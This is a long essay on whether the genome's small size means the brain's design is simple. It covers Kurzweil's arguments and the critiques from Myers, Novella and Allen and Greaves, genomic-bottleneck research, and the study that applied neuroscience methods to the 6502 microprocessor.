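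A figure near 50 million bytes is still defensible on other grounds. Much human DNA seems to have no function, since mutations pile up in it without doing harm. Comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves roughly 5 to 10% of the sequence, or about 40 to 80 million bytes. But this means discarding DNA that looks useless, which requires a biological judgement that no compression program can make. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador mentions in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), but its brain presumably does not have 40 times as much design.

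Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend on the smaller figures, because even 775 million bytes is tiny compared with the data needed to list the brain's connections. Recording one connection means identifying which of 86 billion neurons it goes to, which takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits. For 100 trillion connections, the list comes to 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes, about 600,000 times the size of the genome. Zador uses a rounder figure of 100 billion neurons, which gives 37 bits per connection and almost the same total. He describes the genome as at least six orders of magnitude too small, which is slightly more than his own figures give. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the wiring data were a million times greater than the information in the genome. That is about right for the full genome, but against his figure of 23 million bytes the ratio would be 20 million.

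The list could be shortened by leaving out the order of each neuron's targets, which doesn't matter. That would reduce it to about 28 bits per connection. Because most connections are local, it could be compressed further. But even at one bit per connection, the list would be 16,000 times the size of the genome, and none of these totals includes the strengths of the synapses.

The same calculation gives very different results for smaller animals:

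| Animal | Neurons | Connections | Bits per connection | Wiring list | Genome at 2 bits per base | Wiring ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | 7,000 | 8 | 7 kilobytes | 25 megabytes | 0.0003 |
| Fruit fly (brain only) | 139,000 | 50 million | 17 | 107 megabytes | about 40 megabytes | about 3 |
| Human (brain only) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 36 | 450 terabytes | 775 megabytes | about 600,000 |

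The worm's genome has room for thousands of copies of its wiring list, and Zador notes that worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A fly's genome is too small to hold its wiring list. Zador calls this gap between the genome's capacity and the information in the wiring the genomic bottleneck. Large brains must therefore grow their connections by following rules, and a short rule can wire a great many neurons. For example, neurons form a grid if each one connects to its four nearest neighbours. De Domenico draws the same contrast between storing a network as a list and storing the mechanism by which each neuron makes its connections.

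### The exchange with Myers and Novella

In August 2010 Kurzweil presented the genome argument in a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to press reports, he said that about half of the 50 million bytes described the brain, and that this was equivalent to a million lines of code. According to one report, he also promised a reverse-engineered brain within a decade.

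PZ Myers, who studies how embryos develop, replied within days. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, a repost of his first response, he wrote that "The genome is not the program; it's the data." In his view the program is the development of the organism, during which the regulatory parts of the genome interact with the environment. To follow that process from the DNA, one would have to know what every protein involved does and which others it affects. He correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer one unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of its functions. By the end of that year DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the structures of many proteins from their sequences, but a protein's structure does not fully describe what it does.

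Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, and that Myers had mistaken the purpose of the genome argument. He was using the genome to argue that the brain's innate design had to be much smaller than the trillions of lines of code that some people thought a comparable system would take. He was not proposing to work out the brain by decoding DNA. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* quotes him as saying that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment." He added that the brain's design is highly repetitive, with one module repeated about ten billion times in the cerebellum and another about a billion times in the cortex.

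Myers was not persuaded, and wrote on Freethought Blogs that if a seed starts a process and later interactions keep adding information, the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. He accepted that the cortex has similar elements in broad arrays, but said that each pyramidal cell, a type of large neuron, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome does not specify these differences, which matter. He also complained that Kurzweil had never estimated how much researchers already knew about the brain or how much they had left to learn. Without those estimates, exponential growth does not imply any particular date.

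The neurologist Steven Novella thought Myers too harsh but mostly agreed with him. On Skepticblog, he objected that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment, because the environment includes the body. Brain systems also organise themselves through use. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation, binocular vision needs two working eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. Each copy of a repeated module connects to different places, so "repeat a billion times" omits much of the design. He allowed that Kurzweil might have a point about the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons matches the visual field, but he considered this the easiest case.

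They disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggests. All three accepted that nobody could reverse engineer the brain from its DNA alone. They disputed only whether one can infer anything about the brain's complexity from the size of the genome.

### What the genome does limit

Description length makes that question precise. For a given computer U, the description length of an object x is

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

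where p stands for a program and U(p) for its output. Let x be the complete wiring of one newborn's brain. A program could produce it from the genome, a simulation of the machinery that reads the genome, the inputs that reached the brain before birth, and a record of the chance events along the way. Ignoring a few bits needed to join these together,

K(wiring) ≤ genome + machinery + inputs + chance

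Kurzweil counted only the genome. Whether that was fair depends on the other three terms.

The weakness in Myers's seed argument is that protein interactions, however intricate, add nothing to the description length if they follow from the genome and the chemistry of the cell. A simulation can compute them as it runs. Additional information can enter only from outside or by chance. His snowflake comparison is a better objection, because the differences between pyramidal cells do add to the length, though many probably come from chance.

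Chance may account for a large part of the 450 terabytes. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that genetically identical animals develop differently in effectively identical environments, and De Domenico likewise holds that growth rules do not uniquely determine the wiring. Kurzweil correctly said as early as 2001 that the wiring involves a great deal of randomness. An engineer who wants to build a mind, but not a particular person's, can ignore most of these chance details. If identical twins have different wiring and can both think, the details in which they differ are not essential to thinking, though someone who wanted to emulate one of the twins would need them.

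Novella's objection concerns the inputs, and some of them come from the brain's own tissue. Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, describes an example in The Transmitter's *When is self-organization a mechanism in brain development?* (2026). Before the retina's light-sensitive cells mature, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across it in random directions. Neighbouring cells fire together more often than distant ones, so the brain strengthens their synapses and prunes those of cells farther apart. Hiesinger asks whether a process that needs activity and learning can count as genetically encoded. It can for the purpose of measuring description length, because the waves arise inside the developing retina and bring in no information about the world.

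Information does come in from the world once the eyes open. But a developing visual cortex probably needs ordinary scenes rather than particular ones, and an engineer could supply those with a camera. Novella showed that the design is incomplete without an environment, but not that it is long.

### The machinery that reads it

The machinery that reads the genome is a bigger problem for Kurzweil. A genome works as a program only inside a fertilised egg, which is a very unusual computer. Mathematicians have proved that switching from one general-purpose computer to another changes an object's description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other. They normally ignore this amount, but it matters a great deal here because running a human genome on silicon would take a program that imitates a living cell, and then billions of cells acting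 on each other.

One could write that program from basic physics. The laws would take up only a few pages (the starting state of the egg would take more), but no foreseeable computer could simulate every atom in a growing brain. A simplified simulation could run fast enough, but finding out which simplifications are safe would require much of the biology Myers was talking about. Nobody knows how long such a program would be. Kurzweil's limit may be correct in principle and still be of little use to an engineer estimating the work ahead.

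Mitchell and Cheney make the difficulty more concrete by comparing the genome to the middle layer of a variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network. Engineers might train such a network on pictures of horses. Its first half compresses each picture into a narrow layer with few units, and its second half expands the result back into a picture. The narrow layer can't store every detail, so it comes to represent what the pictures have in common, and the network can generate new horses by sampling from it. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the narrow layer, and the embryo's cells do the expanding. Unlike the network, an embryo must also build the machinery for this expansion as it grows.

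On this view, nobody could read the genome as a list of instructions. Apart from the sequences of proteins and RNA, DNA encodes only how strongly molecules bind to one another, and these affinities jointly influence which genes each cell uses. Mitchell and Cheney reject the comparison with a blueprint because each part of a blueprint matches a part of the building, and they reject "program" because it suggests explicit steps in a fixed order. If they are right, "a million lines of code" is misleading even if the size is correct, because a short file may not contain any line that a person could understand. Their proposal is still an analogy, though, and they leave open, among other questions, how much the physics of cells contributes by itself.

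In The Transmitter's *The genome offers a recipe, not a blueprint, for the brain* (2026), Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares the genome to a box of cake mix. The box holds ingredients and a few directions, but the cake's texture and smell appear only in the oven. She argues that the wiring between each pair of neurons and the border between the secondary visual cortex and its neighbour likewise emerge from simpler processes, rather than being specified by genes.

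Fiete's account supports Kurzweil's belief in a short design, but the design leaves out the biological processes that carry it out, and an engineer has to find a substitute for them. That substitute may sometimes be simple. For the retinal waves, it is probably enough to have neighbouring cells fire together and to strengthen the synapses between cells that do. A programmer can write both rules in a few lines without simulating proteins. Kurzweil's optimism was reasonable if most of brain development can be simplified in this way, but nobody has established how much of it can.

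### A short design can be hard to find

An engineer with a perfect simulation of the machinery would need only the right 50 million bytes, but there would be too many possible files to search without clues. Fifty million bytes is 400 million bits, which allows 2 to the power of 400 million files, a number with about 120 million digits.

Observing the finished brain provides clues to the rules behind it, but how useful they are depends on the process that produced it. The product of two 300-digit prime numbers completely determines those primes, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from it. Brain scans likewise show only the result of growth, chance and learning. Working backwards from scans to the rules might turn out to be easy, but the rules' shortness does not guarantee that.

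Working forwards from the genome to the brain is also hard. Geneticists declared the human genome essentially complete in 2003, and anyone can download it. Researchers have had a compact encoding of the genetic part of the design for more than twenty years, but they have not learned from it how the cortex works. In *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Hiesinger says that growing a brain takes very little information compared with describing the finished one, but that nobody can predict the finished brain from that information without growing it. Evolution produced the brain without such predictions, through a search that Zador describes as taking hundreds of millions of years and countless quadrillions of animals.

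Kurzweil can fairly reply that he always meant to study grown brains, region by region, and that the genome shows only that there is a limited amount to discover. This answers the charge that he misunderstood biology, but his timetable still depends on an estimate of the effort, which the size of the genome does not provide.

### What learning adds

Artificial neural networks show that a short design can produce something much larger. The code that trains a large language model can fit in a few thousand lines, or roughly 100 kilobytes, excluding the standard software libraries it uses. A network with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, two million times as much. The learned content comes from the training data. Zador gives an example of a one-sentence instruction that leads to a large network: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well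 as possible.

These examples are probably the best support for Kurzweil's view that a compact design can produce great ability. They also show the limits of that view, because researchers took decades to develop that short code, and it produces nothing without the data and a lot of computing.

Kurzweil thinks experience adds vastly more information to the mind than the genome supplies, while Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Learning from labelled examples seems too slow to explain such abilities. One system for answering questions about images needed more than ten million examples, and a child asking a question every second, day and night,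 would take nearly four months to collect that many.

He thinks the genome supplies a scaffold, such as brain circuits predisposed to deal with faces, and experience fills in particular faces. He concedes that humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, which means evidence from spiders and colts may not apply to humans. But if a good part of human ability does depend on such scaffolds, a builder cannot replace the innate design with a simple learning rule and would have to include many specific results of evolution. Fifty million bytes is short for a description of a brain, but it would make a very long theory. It is about the length of fifty long novels, and after real compression every letter would matter.

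Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether useful abilities can pass through such a narrow channel. They gave each neuron in an artificial network a short label and trained a much smaller network to convert any pair of labels into the strength of the connection between those neurons. The small network represented the genome, since it could generate the entire large one. They compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and some of the regenerated networks performed almost as well as fully trained ones before any further learning. The tasks were far simpler than anything a human brain does, and it is uncertain whether the method would work at 600,000-fold compression.

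Khan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, use the same idea to predict that animals under tighter genomic constraints should change more with experience after birth, because learning has to supply what the genome cannot. Humans fit this prediction well, but it is a weak test of the idea because large-brained animals also tend to live longer and have more time to learn, which could produce the same pattern.

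### Working back from the limits

Kurzweil used the genome's size only as a reason for optimism, but Kerstjens and Zador, in *Could a computer scientist build a brain?* (2026), use it as a clue to the brain's design. In their engineering problem, a computer scientist receives a brain's complete wiring diagram and must write a program that a single cell can run to turn itself into that brain. The program must fit into about a gigabyte and finish within about a year, and the same approach must work for a worm's 302 neurons and for the billions in a human brain.

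These limits rule out the obvious solutions. Storing the target of every synapse would take far too much space, and letting axons, the fibres that carry neurons' signals, search blindly for their targets would take far too long. An axon that could test one neuron per second would need about 2,700 years to try all 86 billion. Kerstjens and Zador argue that the programmer, working within these limits, would be pushed towards the strategies that embryos use. They conclude that the brain's design "may be recoverable" by asking how a genome must specify it, rather than by taking the brain apart.

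Kerstjens, Zador and collaborators at Harvard and ETH Zürich have proposed one mechanism of this kind in the journal *Neuron*. According to SciTechDaily's *How Does a Single Cell Build a Brain?* (2026), it concerns how a cell determines its position. A cell can detect only itself and its neighbours, and chemical signals weaken with distance, so they cannot easily organise something as large as a brain. The researchers suggest that cells get part of the information they need from their ancestry. Cells descended from the same progenitor tend to stay close together and inherit some of its internal state. A cell's pattern of gene activity can therefore indicate roughly which part of the brain it is in, without a long-distance signal.

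The team first showed with a mathematical model that lineage could produce organised structure. They then examined gene expression in developing mouse brains and confirmed the findings in zebrafish, whose brains are much smaller. This is encouraging for those who hope the design is short, because one simple principle seems to work across brains of different sizes. But lineage works alongside chemical signalling, and knowing a cell's position is not enough to tell which other cells it should connect to.

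Even a complete theory of this kind would explain how a brain builds itself, not how it thinks. In Marr's terms, it would describe where the hardware comes from, but someone would still have to identify the algorithm. An engineer might skip that step by growing an artificial brain from the recovered rules and educating it, but that would be closer to emulation than to the understanding Kurzweil had in mind. The limits that make Kerstjens and Zador's approach promising apply only to things that grow from a single cell. A computer program doesn't have to fit into a genome or wire itself within a year, so the design that best meets those limits may not be the easiest to build.

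## The complexity brake of 2011, and whether more data bring understanding

The critics of 2010 argued about how much there is to discover in the brain. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that discovery would get harder as researchers went deeper. Allen supported the field and had founded the Allen Institute for Brain Science in 2003 to map brains on an industrial scale. *The Singularity Isn't Near*, his essay with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, appeared in *MIT Technology Review* that October and disputed Kurzweil's forecast that the singularity would come by 2045. The singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than people change the world too fast for anyone to foresee the result.

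### The argument

Allen and Greaves agreed with Kurzweil that a fast enough computer is useless without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), which reconstructs their argument, lists three ways to get that software. Scientists could work out in detail how the brain produces thought, engineers could duplicate a brain, or programmers could create an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

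They put most weight on the scientific route because they believed nobody could write the software without a deep understanding of cognition. To meet Kurzweil's schedule, that understanding would have to grow faster and faster, and they doubted it would, partly because neuroscience advances irregularly. Years of slow laboratory work alternate with unpredictable discoveries, such as that of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of heavily used synapses. Some of these discoveries force researchers to rethink what they had considered settled.

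Their other reason was the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories must become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Irregular progress makes the date of AGI hard to forecast, but a lucky discovery could bring it early as easily as a lack of discoveries could delay it, so only the brake is a reason to expect it late.

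Allen and Greaves also used a bird to explain why better scans would not be enough. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they wrote that to simulate a bird's flight in software, "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient." The programmer would also have to know how the parts work together. Such a diagram doesn't show how hard the muscles pull, how the feathers bend under load, how air moves over the wing, or how the nervous system corrects for a gust.

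The example is convincing about simulating birds, but less convincing about building a machine that flies. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that birds, like brains, were complicated, mysterious and efficient, and that engineers built aeroplanes without explaining them. The engineers mostly lacked a light, powerful engine and a means of control. The example therefore supports Allen and Greaves's case against copying a brain from its anatomy, but it doesn't show that we need a science of thought before we can build a thinking machine.

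### How strong a brake?

Exponentially improving tools can absorb a large underestimate of the work if the total amount of work is fixed. The complexity brake denies that it is fixed, so the outcome depends on how quickly the difficulty grows. Let u be the depth of understanding that researchers have reached. Suppose the power of their tools grows as e^(rt), while the cost of each further step grows as e^(bu). Then

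du/dt ∝ e^(rt) / e^(bu), which in the long run gives u ≈ (r/b) × t

Understanding grows at a steady rate because the exponential growth in difficulty cancels the exponential improvement in tools. If each level of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before, and the tools double in power every two and a half years, researchers finish one level every two and a half years.

If the effort each level takes grows more slowly, say as some power p of the depth already reached, the brake is much weaker, and understanding still grows exponentially, at a rate of r/(p + 1). Allen and Greaves's argument therefore requires the difficulty to increase exponentially or nearly so. Even then, a steady pace would get through ten remaining levels in 25 years. They would be right about 2045 only if there are many levels, or if each takes far more than twice as much effort as the last. Nobody has counted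 the levels or measured the effort they take. AI Impacts similarly objects that, without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, slow progress and a long way to go do not together imply that researchers will miss a particular date.

Novella had anticipated the complexity brake argument during the 2010 dispute. In a post from The NESS (2010), he called the Human Genome Project the perfect example for Kurzweil because the last tenth of the genome was as difficult to decode as the first. Such a project suits tools that keep doubling in power. Novella thought understanding the brain was different because each advance in knowledge exposes another level of complexity.

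Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes how Christof Koch, the chief scientific officer of Allen's institute, tried to quantify the problem in 2012. Because the parts of a brain, unlike gas molecules, are not interchangeable, Koch counted their possible interactions using Bell numbers, which give the number of ways to sort a set of objects into groups. Three objects can be grouped in 5 ways and ten in 115,975. For two million neurons, his figure for the visual cortex, the Bell number has more than nine million digits. Koch estimated that working through the interactions would take on the order of ten million years, even with computers improving at the pace of Moore's law.

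That is a very loose upper limit on the work, because most sets of neurons never interact as a group and would not need to be examined. Koch himself described a way to reduce it, by treating strongly interacting parts as a module and then studying only the interactions between modules. Ten parts divided into two modules of five leave 52 groupings inside each module and 2 between them, or 106 instead of 115,975. The saving is enormous if the brain really does divide in this way, so Koch's arithmetic mainly shows how much depends on whether the brain is decomposable.

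### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in the same magazine with *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. Even if that complaint was fair, it has no bearing on the complexity brake.

Allen and Greaves overstated their case by claiming, as the science writer Matt Ridley reports, that evolution had fitted each of the brain's structures exactly to one job. Kurzweil's best point was his reply that the brain is redundant. He argued that a design as short as the genome must repeat a few circuits many times, and that the copies come to differ through learning. This argument defeats the claim that evolution shaped every circuit individually.

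Repetition in the brain doesn't defeat the complexity brake, because it reduces the number of things researchers have to explain without making any one of them easier to explain. The cerebellum is about as repetitive as a brain structure can be, yet modellers were still adding functionally important connections to its standard circuit in 2022. The small size of the genome also doesn't indicate how much effort it takes to find the brain's design.

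Kurzweil also relied on accelerating tools. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reproduces his answers to critics from 2005, where he already argued that every aspect of reverse engineering the brain was speeding up, including knowledge at every level of its operation. Allen and Greaves could accept all his claims about scanners and computers and still reject the claim about knowledge. To support that claim, Kurzweil had examples of successful models but no measurement of how fast understanding was growing.

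To show that software improves as well as hardware, he cited a report by the US president's science advisers. Computers solved one benchmark problem in production planning about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. This is strong evidence against the view that algorithms hardly improve. However, researchers could always tell whether a new algorithm was better because the planning problem was defined exactly in mathematical terms from the start, while Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone could state what the brain computes.

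Kurzweil accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", the habit of being so absorbed in the next obstacle that one can't imagine progress ten steps ahead. This habit might explain why an expert would be too pessimistic, but it isn't evidence that Allen's view is false.

In his reply, Kurzweil comes closest to answering the argument when he clarifies what he wants from neuroscience. He was looking for biologically inspired methods that could speed up AI research, not proposing to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He thought insights into how the brain transforms sound had sped up his own work on speech recognition. If hints are enough, engineers don't need the complete account of cognition that Allen and Greaves considered so far off. But borrowing hints is much less ambitious than extracting the brain's principles. A forecast based on it has to rest on how fast AI is improving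 by other means, because no amount of brain scanning can predict when the next useful hint will turn up.

### Copying without understanding

Within days of the essay's publication, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon raised a different objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. On this view, if someone scans a brain in enough detail and runs the model, it will think, even if its builders do not know how it does so. Cannon expected this to happen within the century, unless experts had underestimated the necessary detail by many orders of magnitude.

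Allen and Greaves had considered this route. They argued that even with an excellent scan, engineers would still need to know how each part behaves, and that such knowledge was scarce and not growing exponentially. The two sides mean different things by "understanding". Cannon is right that emulation requires no theory of reasoning or memory, but it does require, as Allen and Greaves say, the rules by which neurons and synapses respond and change, which a picture of their shapes does not supply. The same distinction applies to their bird example. A programmer who did not understand lift could still simulate a bird's flight, but only by modeling the muscles, feathers and airflow correctly.

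Finding those rules is still easier than explaining cognition. An experimenter can stimulate a real neuron and a model neuron identically and compare their responses, but there is no agreed test for a theory of thought. The complexity brake may apply to neurons too, since a single synapse contains roughly a thousand kinds of protein, but emulation doesn't require explaining how the parts produce a mind.

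Cannon was too hopeful about functional MRI. He suggested that it might capture the brain's activity as well as its structure, but it registers changes only over seconds and cannot resolve individual synapses, of which a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about a billion.

### Whether a mind can understand itself

A more general doubt is that a mind might be too simple to understand itself. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter raised this in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), writing that human brains may just happen to be too weak. A giraffe's brain is built much like a human one and can't understand itself, and there is no guarantee that the human brain can.

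Kurzweil quoted this passage in *The Singularity Is Near* and replied that people had already successfully modelled neurons and substantial brain regions, and that the models were improving rapidly. He also thought that a design of some tens of millions of bytes was within human abilities. The successes he meant were mostly in the early stages of hearing and in the cerebellum, so they show that people can understand some parts of the brain, but not that they can understand the parts responsible for understanding.

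Hofstadter himself gave a better answer when he saw "no Goedelian obstacle" to eventually understanding our minds, in a passage reproduced in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*. He was referring to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. He thought it reasonable to want to know how brains work in general, as people know how car engines work in general. A brain cannot hold a complete record of its own state and still have room for anything else, but that limit does not apply to general principles.

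Science is also a collective effort. No engineer keeps a whole modern processor in mind or needs to, because engineers, unlike giraffes, can divide the work and write down what they learn. This approach works only if the explanation comes in pieces small enough for one person to follow. If the shortest adequate account of the brain had a million clauses that made sense only together, writing it down would help very little. One way to find out how serious this problem is would be to study machines whose workings are already known.

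### Lazebnik's radio

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves (apoptosis), was frustrated that his field kept collecting facts but could predict little. In the essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined his colleagues trying to repair a broken transistor radio with the methods they used on cells.

They first get funding to buy many identical working radios. They take these apart and classify the components by shape, size and colour. Then they fire metal particles at more radios from close range and record which damaged parts go with which faults. Eventually someone finds a wire whose loss silences the radio, and traces it to a long metal rod, the antenna. A rival laboratory finds that the radio can play some stations without the rod, and the two groups argue about which part matters most.

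Lazebnik allowed that such a catalogue would be enough to fix a radio with a missing or burnt-out part. It would not be enough if an adjustable component were at the wrong setting, because the component would look normal and its correct setting depends on the values of the others. Electronics engineers can fix such a radio because their standard circuit notation records how the components are connected and what their values are. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a similar formal language.

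He was making fun of biologists, not running an experiment. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, updated the joke with a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few whose only problem is the display and finds that all of them have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

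### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out the experiment on a real design, the MOS 6502. This processor ran the Apple I, and a near-identical version ran the Atari games console of the late 1970s. Enthusiasts had already photographed the silicon of several chips through a microscope, traced the processor's 3,510 main transistors and their connections, and used the results to write a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. With it, Jonas and Kording could read or alter any transistor at any moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a brain. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

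They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the animal's behaviours. The games started up and ran without a player, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play them and nobody had reconstructed the joystick circuits.

Any electrical engineering student knows what a satisfying explanation of the processor would include. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals switch on the right modules, such as the registers, which hold numbers, or the arithmetic unit, which adds them. Each module consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. The test was whether standard neuroscience methods would lead towards this description.

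Jonas and Kording took an algorithm for finding cell types in brain wiring and applied it to the part of the chip around three registers. It sorted the transistors into groups with recognisably different roles. One group contained transistors that store a value between ticks of the clock, and two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" reflected each transistor's position in the circuit. The grouping did not show what the circuit was for.

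**Lesions.** They disabled each transistor in turn by jamming it on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Those 186 do simple jobs that have nothing to do with any particular game, but researchers who got the same result in a brain might conclude that they had found the parts responsible for *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders*. A transistor might matter to *Donkey Kong* alone because no other game needed a certain operation before its first picture.

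Neuroscientists often characterise a neuron by its tuning curve, a plot of its firing rate against some feature of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted a transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted the rate of spikes against the brightness of the latest point on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. They knew that none of the transistors they displayed controlled brightness directly, and the apparent preference probably came from differences between stages of the game.

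Pairs of transistors on the chip were only very weakly correlated, yet a model that treated transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how often many of them switched together. The same is true of real neurons. The average activity of whole areas of the chip also resembled brain recordings, with rhythms that varied from area to area and a spread of frequencies that roughly followed a power law. These rhythms were by-products of the chip's computation, though some researchers take such a spread as a sign that the brain sits near a critical point between order and disorder.

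**Influence between areas.** Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of sums, and that the decoder affects the status bits. It failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Without the diagram, a researcher could not have told the true results from the false ones.

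Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all the transistors during *Space Invaders* with six underlying signals. Two of the six followed the two phases of the processor's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This was the most successful analysis, since those signals do organise the chip's activity. But Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparison with a list of 25 signals whose purposes they knew, and no such list exists for a brain. Knowing that a chip has a clock also explains very little about what it computes.

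The chip is organised as a hierarchy, with transistors inside gates, gates inside adders and adders inside the arithmetic unit. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, partly because none of them tested for it. A tuning curve relates one transistor to one variable, and the dimensionality method treats activity as a sum of a few signals, though transistors combine their inputs in nonlinear ways. The same adder serves every game, so comparing games is a poor way to find it. More data of the same kind would have made all these results more precise but no more informative.

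### Objections to the study

The most serious complaint is about the choice of behaviours. Starting a video game uses much of the processor at once, and checking whether the first picture appears is like testing a patient only for signs of life. A good neuroscientist would try to isolate one ability. Jonas and Kording concede that the lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single sum, and that they could in principle have written a program to make it do so. They reply that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since even simple tasks involve attention, perception and movement together. That is true, but psychologists have spent a century designing tasks that differ in only one respect, and Jonas and Kording gave the chip no such tasks.

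In a MetaFilter discussion of an early version, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), several people objected that the study damaged the wrong thing, because a game's behaviour comes from its program and the processor merely executes it. One commenter observed that since the 1970s hackers have worked out how programs function by altering pieces of them in memory, which is a successful kind of lesion study. Another replied that neuroscience has no concept of a "program" separate from the hardware, and that the brain may not have one. The hackers succeed because they already know, before they start, that computers store instructions in memory and that a processor carries them out.

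That leads to the complaint that the study had no hypotheses. In 2017 the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, used the microprocessor result to argue that researchers should not expect to infer what governs behaviour from the machinery alone. They should first analyse the behaviour carefully, so that they know what they want the machinery to explain, a view Marr would have shared. Jonas and Kording accept much of this, writing that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They think neuroscientists would fail to understand a microprocessor with their current approaches, which is a narrower conclusion than their title suggests. Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes the aim as exposing weaknesses in how researchers analyse large datasets.

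The remaining doubt is whether a chip is enough like a brain. Nearly half the transistors were indispensable, whereas brains lose neurons all the time without failing. Engineers designed the chip with cleanly separated modules, while the brain evolved, and its cells are noisy and vary widely. Most of these differences make the chip easier to analyse. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether a brain has a hierarchy like the chip's.

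An experiment by the engineer Adrian Thompson in the 1990s suggests that evolved hardware can be hard to understand. He used artificial evolution to configure a ten-by-ten array of logic cells to tell a low tone from a high one. A designer would have used a clock to time the waves, but the array had none. The evolved circuit worked anyway, and Thompson admitted that he hadn't "the faintest idea" how. The configuration depended on physical quirks of the particular chip, so it did not work reliably on another.

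I would be wrong to treat the study as proof that the brain is beyond analysis.

### Artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks make a fairer test than a microprocessor.

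## The pattern recognition theory of mind, 2012

Kurzweil's timetable depended on finding a simple description of the neocortex, which he thought was the least understood part of the brain. He proposed one, the pattern recognition theory of mind, in *How to Create a Mind* (Kurzweil, 2012). He argued that a single mechanism for recognising, remembering and predicting patterns, repeated hundreds of millions of times, produces every kind of human thought. If he is right, an engineer who wants to build an AGI mainly has to understand one small circuit and how its copies connect.

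The theory is much older than the evidence Kurzweil gives for it. According to Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, he wrote a paper at 14 proposing that the brain was essentially a pattern recogniser. In a later TED talk, *Ray Kurzweil on Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*, he admitted that there had been very little evidence at the time, but said that neuroscience had since supplied plenty.

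### How a recogniser works

The basic unit in Kurzweil's theory is the pattern recogniser, a group of about 100 neurons that learns to detect one pattern. Wadhawan (2014), in *Kurzweil's Pattern-Recognition Theory of Mind*, explains that each pattern has lower-level patterns as its inputs and is itself part of higher-level ones. For example, the brain does not need a separate description of the letter A for each word that contains it, because the output of an A recogniser can connect to the recognisers for all those words.

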